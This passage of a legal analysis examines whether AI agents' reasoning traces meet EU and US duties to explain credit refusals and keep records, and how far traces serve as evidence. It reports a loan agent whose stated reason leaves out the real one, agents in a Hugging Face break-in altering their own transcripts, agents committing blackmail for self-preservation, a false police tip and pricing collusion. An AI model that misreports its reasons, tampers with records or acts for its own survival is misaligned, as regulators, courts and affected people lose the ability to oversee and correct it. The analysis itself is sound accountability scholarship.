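Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right covers at least decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically.

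The rule would probably still apply to the bank if a loan officer signed whatever the agent recommended. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. That case involved a separate scoring company, but the reasoning seems to apply to an agent inside the bank too.

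The leading case on what the information must contain, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), closely resembles the loan example. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the scoring company told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court that referred the case said there were clear signs that this information was false.

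The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Without that explanation, she could not use her right to contest the decision. The Court also held that a company cannot comply just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining.

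The loan agent's texts fall short of this standard. Its private reasoning might run to hundreds of lines on a real application, which would be too long even if it were accurate. The letter is short and clear, but it doesn't describe what the agent actually applied. The Court also requires that the person can tell which of her personal data the company used, and the letter doesn't indicate that this included the betting payments.

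The engineer's reruns come much closer. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is what a rerun measures. A bank could then give an applicant a one-sentence explanation that she can dispute: "We would probably have approved this loan without the payments to a betting site." This was a suggestion to the Austrian court about credit profiling, not a general rule, and a bank would still have to find the right detail to vary. But the suggestion means a bank can comply without knowing how the model works inside, as long as it tests the agent's decisions.

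The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers some cases that the GDPR misses. It gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. Borrowers can also ask for a human review, but a reviewer who relied on the agent's letter would check the sum, find it correct and confirm the refusal.

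### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a similar right to people affected by decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. They can ask the company using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in making the decision and of the decision's main elements.

A trace can supply only part of this. It doesn't show whether a loan officer read the agent's recommendation, or how often officers overrule it, so the bank itself has to explain the system's role. The letter also still omits the detail that decided the case, so it can hardly be a meaningful account of the decision's main elements. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so it adds little for a loan decision that the GDPR or the credit directive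 covers.

It is hard to say whether Article 86 applies yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national preparations were late (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, European Parliament and Council, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists credit assessment among the uses whose obligations the amendment postponed. But the amended timetable, in *Article 113*, postpones only three sections of one chapter for these uses, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and provisions not listed in the timetable apply from 2 August 2026.

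An applicant could therefore argue that she has had the right since August. The bank could answer that Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and that the rule classifying credit systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The applicant's reading is closer to the wording, but the bank's makes better sense of the delay as a whole, since the bank would otherwise have to explain a system before its developer had to supply the documentation. The applicant has little reason to press the point, because she can rely on the GDPR instead, which the 2026 regulation did not amend.

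### Specific reasons in the United States

An American lender would have to send the applicant a notice, normally within 30 days of receiving her completed application. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

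The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This standard is less demanding than the European court's in one respect, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason even if the applicant cannot tell whether hers was too short or too long. The commentary also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant.

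A lender could take the reasons for its notice from the loan agent's trace. The notice would then cite "excessive obligations in relation to income", which appears on the regulation's sample form, so it would look normal but leave out the principal reason.

The lender might argue that the agent did consider her debts. The commentary gives this some support, because when a lender uses judgement rather than statistical scoring, the reasons must relate to factors that the person deciding actually reviewed. A general-purpose language model is probably not a scoring system in the regulation's sense, since nobody derived it statistically from the lender's past borrowers, and the agent certainly read the figures for her debts. But the regulation still requires the *principal* reasons, and the reruns show that her debts were not among them.

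In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, warned lenders that they could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific reasons. Congress put the requirement for specific reasons in the Act itself, so the duty does not depend on such circulars, which the Bureau can withdraw, as it did with 67 guidance documents in May 2025.

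### Records for supervisors

Record-keeping rules mostly concern what happened, so the execution log matters more under them than the trace does. Whether a company must legally keep the trace depends on wording that legislators wrote for other purposes.

| Rule | What the firm must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for credit systems from 2 December 2027 | Logs that the system generates automatically | At least six months |
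| Regulation B, for US consumer loans | The application and recorded information used to evaluate it | 25 months |
| EU rules for investment firms (MiFIR) | Data on all orders and transactions | Five years |
| US rules for brokers (SEC Rule 17a-4) | Communications about the firm's business | Three years |

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events that help people spot risks and monitor the system. A tool call is clearly an event, but the Act doesn't mention reasoning text, so a sentence of private reasoning may or may not count as one. Regulation B may be broader, because it requires lenders to keep recorded information used to evaluate an application. If the agent wrote "40% of income" and then relied on that figure, the line is arguably such information, and the lender should keep it.

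Firms that trade by algorithm have much more detailed duties. In the EU, their transaction reports must identify the algorithm responsible for the investment decision and the one that carried it out. High-frequency traders must keep time-sequenced records of every order, including cancellations, and firms have to record material changes to their trading software and who approved them. A supervisor can also ask for a description of the trading strategy. (The manufacturer in the treasury example isn't an investment firm, so most of these duties would fall on its broker.)

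Those rules suit conventional software, whose code determines what it will do with a given input. A supervisor who has the code and the market data can work out why the software sold. For a language-model agent, the equivalent record would be the exact model version, its instructions and everything it had read. But rules that require records of orders and software changes do not clearly cover the news items in the agent's context.

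Regulators have not settled whether a reasoning trace can meet a legal duty to explain. In 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority told firms that use AI to serve retail investors to document the AI's decision-making processes, data and algorithms. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, said in a December 2025 report that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, and suggested logging prompts and outputs. Neither document requires firms to keep reasoning traces or treats them as a true account of a trade.

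The rules on communications could still cover some of the text. A rationale that a trading agent sends to a risk manager resembles an internal memo. The agent's private reasoning has no recipient, so a broker could plausibly argue that it is not a communication.

### Traces as evidence

A trace can be useful in a dispute even if nobody accepts it as a complete explanation. A court can weigh it alongside the log, the firm's emails and witness testimony.

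The largest example so far is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lepore (2026), in *Is A.I. Above the Law?*, notes that people can reconstruct what happened from the agents' messages to each other and their reasoning traces. But Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and that the agents had researched how to alter them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A court would want a copy that the agent could not edit.

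Interpreting a genuine trace is harder. A crime generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, such as intent, according to an article on Just Security, a law and policy site. Macar and colleagues found that removing lines like "My survival takes precedence" hardly changed whether their agents committed blackmail, so such lines may not be proof of intent, even when they look like it. It is also unclear whose state of mind counts. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), the legal scholars Jason Allen and Florian Gamper argue that liability must ultimately attach to people or to organisations such as companies. On this view the trace is evidence about the bank or the trading firm, and someone has to show how the two are connected.

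Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange, and the exchange reversed the trades. Whether it could do so depended partly on whether the seller knew the other side was making a mistake. The court looked at what the program's author had known and intended when writing it, because a deterministic program only carries out its author's instructions. That approach helps little with a language-model agent, whose developer may never have considered cryptocurrency. If a court used the agent's trace as a substitute for the programmer's knowledge, the words "this price must be an error" would be good evidence that the information was available to the firm's system, but not that anyone at the firm was aware of it.

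Competition law, which mainly targets explicit collusion, raises the same difficulty more sharply. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of an online booking system sent travel agencies a message about capping discounts. The EU court held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have joined in unless it had distanced itself or shown otherwise, but that sending the message did not by itself prove that the agency knew. Suppose a rival's pricing agent now posts a similar message. The execution log can show that a company's agent opened it, and the trace may show that the agent discussed it, but perhaps no employee has seen the message or either record. If the agent's reading counts as the company's knowledge, the log is enough to prove that the company knew. If not, the trace does little to prove it until someone at the company reads the trace.

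A trace is even weaker evidence of collusion when the agents exchange no messages. In experiments, pricing agents have written about collusion while charging nearly competitive prices, and have overcharged buyers without mentioning collusion.

### If nobody can read the reasoning

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems people cannot monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not make systems harder to scrutinize in order to make them more capable. They begin with incidents from 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department.

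The argument is strong for events like these. An attack that hundreds of agents carry out over several days leaves a huge log of commands, many of which would look innocent on their own. If the agents planned it without writing anything legible, investigators would struggle to establish who led, what the agents thought they were allowed to do, or whether a developer had ignored a warning. Companies could also more easily plead ignorance.

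The best reply is that courts have never been able to observe what people were thinking, so the law has rules that don't depend on it. The law can place the duty on the company and hold it responsible even if it doesn't know why its agent made a decision. The bank owes its applicant an accurate reason whether or not its agent writes one, and under the EU ruling it cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. Similarly, EU insider dealing law presumes that someone who holds inside information and trades on the market it concerns has used that information, unless they can show otherwise. If a court treats an agent's information as its company's, a log showing that the agent read a tip before buying would be enough to raise that presumption, and a trace that doesn't mention the tip would do little to rebut it.

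This reply works well when the company is easy to identify and someone can repeat the decision. It works less well for companies further from the user. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. An investigator can also rerun a decision only if the model still exists. Henry reports that METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers could not use it either. Investigators therefore could not check the traces from that incident against reruns, which makes O'Keefe and Winter's concern about legible reasoning more pressing. It also suggests that a duty to preserve the model involved in a serious incident until the investigation ends would be more useful than a duty to keep traces alone.

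### The cost of keeping traces

Keeping all traces reduces the privacy of the people they describe. The loan agent's context contains the applicant's bank statements, with the names of people she paid or who paid her. The agent's reasoning may add more personal data. If it had written "possible gambling addiction", the bank would hold a guess about her health, and the GDPR protects health data especially strictly. The regulation also lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it. A trace that faithfully recorded the guess could therefore create a legal problem that the bank avoids when the agent omits it, so the bank might prefer the less complete trace.

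The applicant could also ask for a copy of the trace. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. An agent's comments on a person's finances look very similar. The Court had held in 2014 that the legal analysis in an official's note on a residence application was not itself personal data, so the bank might be able to withhold lines about its general lending policy. The right of access may therefore give the applicant parts of the agent's private reasoning, which she could use to check the letter.

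The bank may object that its policy of lending above 35% only to strong applicants is a trade secret. The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet* that a company claiming secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The same procedure protects other people's data, so an authority could examine the full statements and traces while the applicant saw only what concerned her.

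A smaller record might avoid some of these problems. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet" for each outcome. It would contain a summary of the agent's plan, its tool calls and their results, information about policy and fairness checks, and hashes of the evidence. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document produces a different code. An auditor could then detect whether someone had altered a bank statement after the refusal, provided the bank had stored the hashes where it couldn't change them.

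Raza and colleagues have not tested the packet on working systems, and a hash cannot replace the document it came from. If the bank deletes the statements after six months and keeps only the hashes, it can no longer rerun the decision without the betting payments. An applicant who complains after that would get the agent's stated reason for the refusal but could not check whether it was the real one. Banks could reduce this risk by running such tests at each refusal and keeping the results, which take up far less space than the traces and reveal less about the applicant's other affairs.
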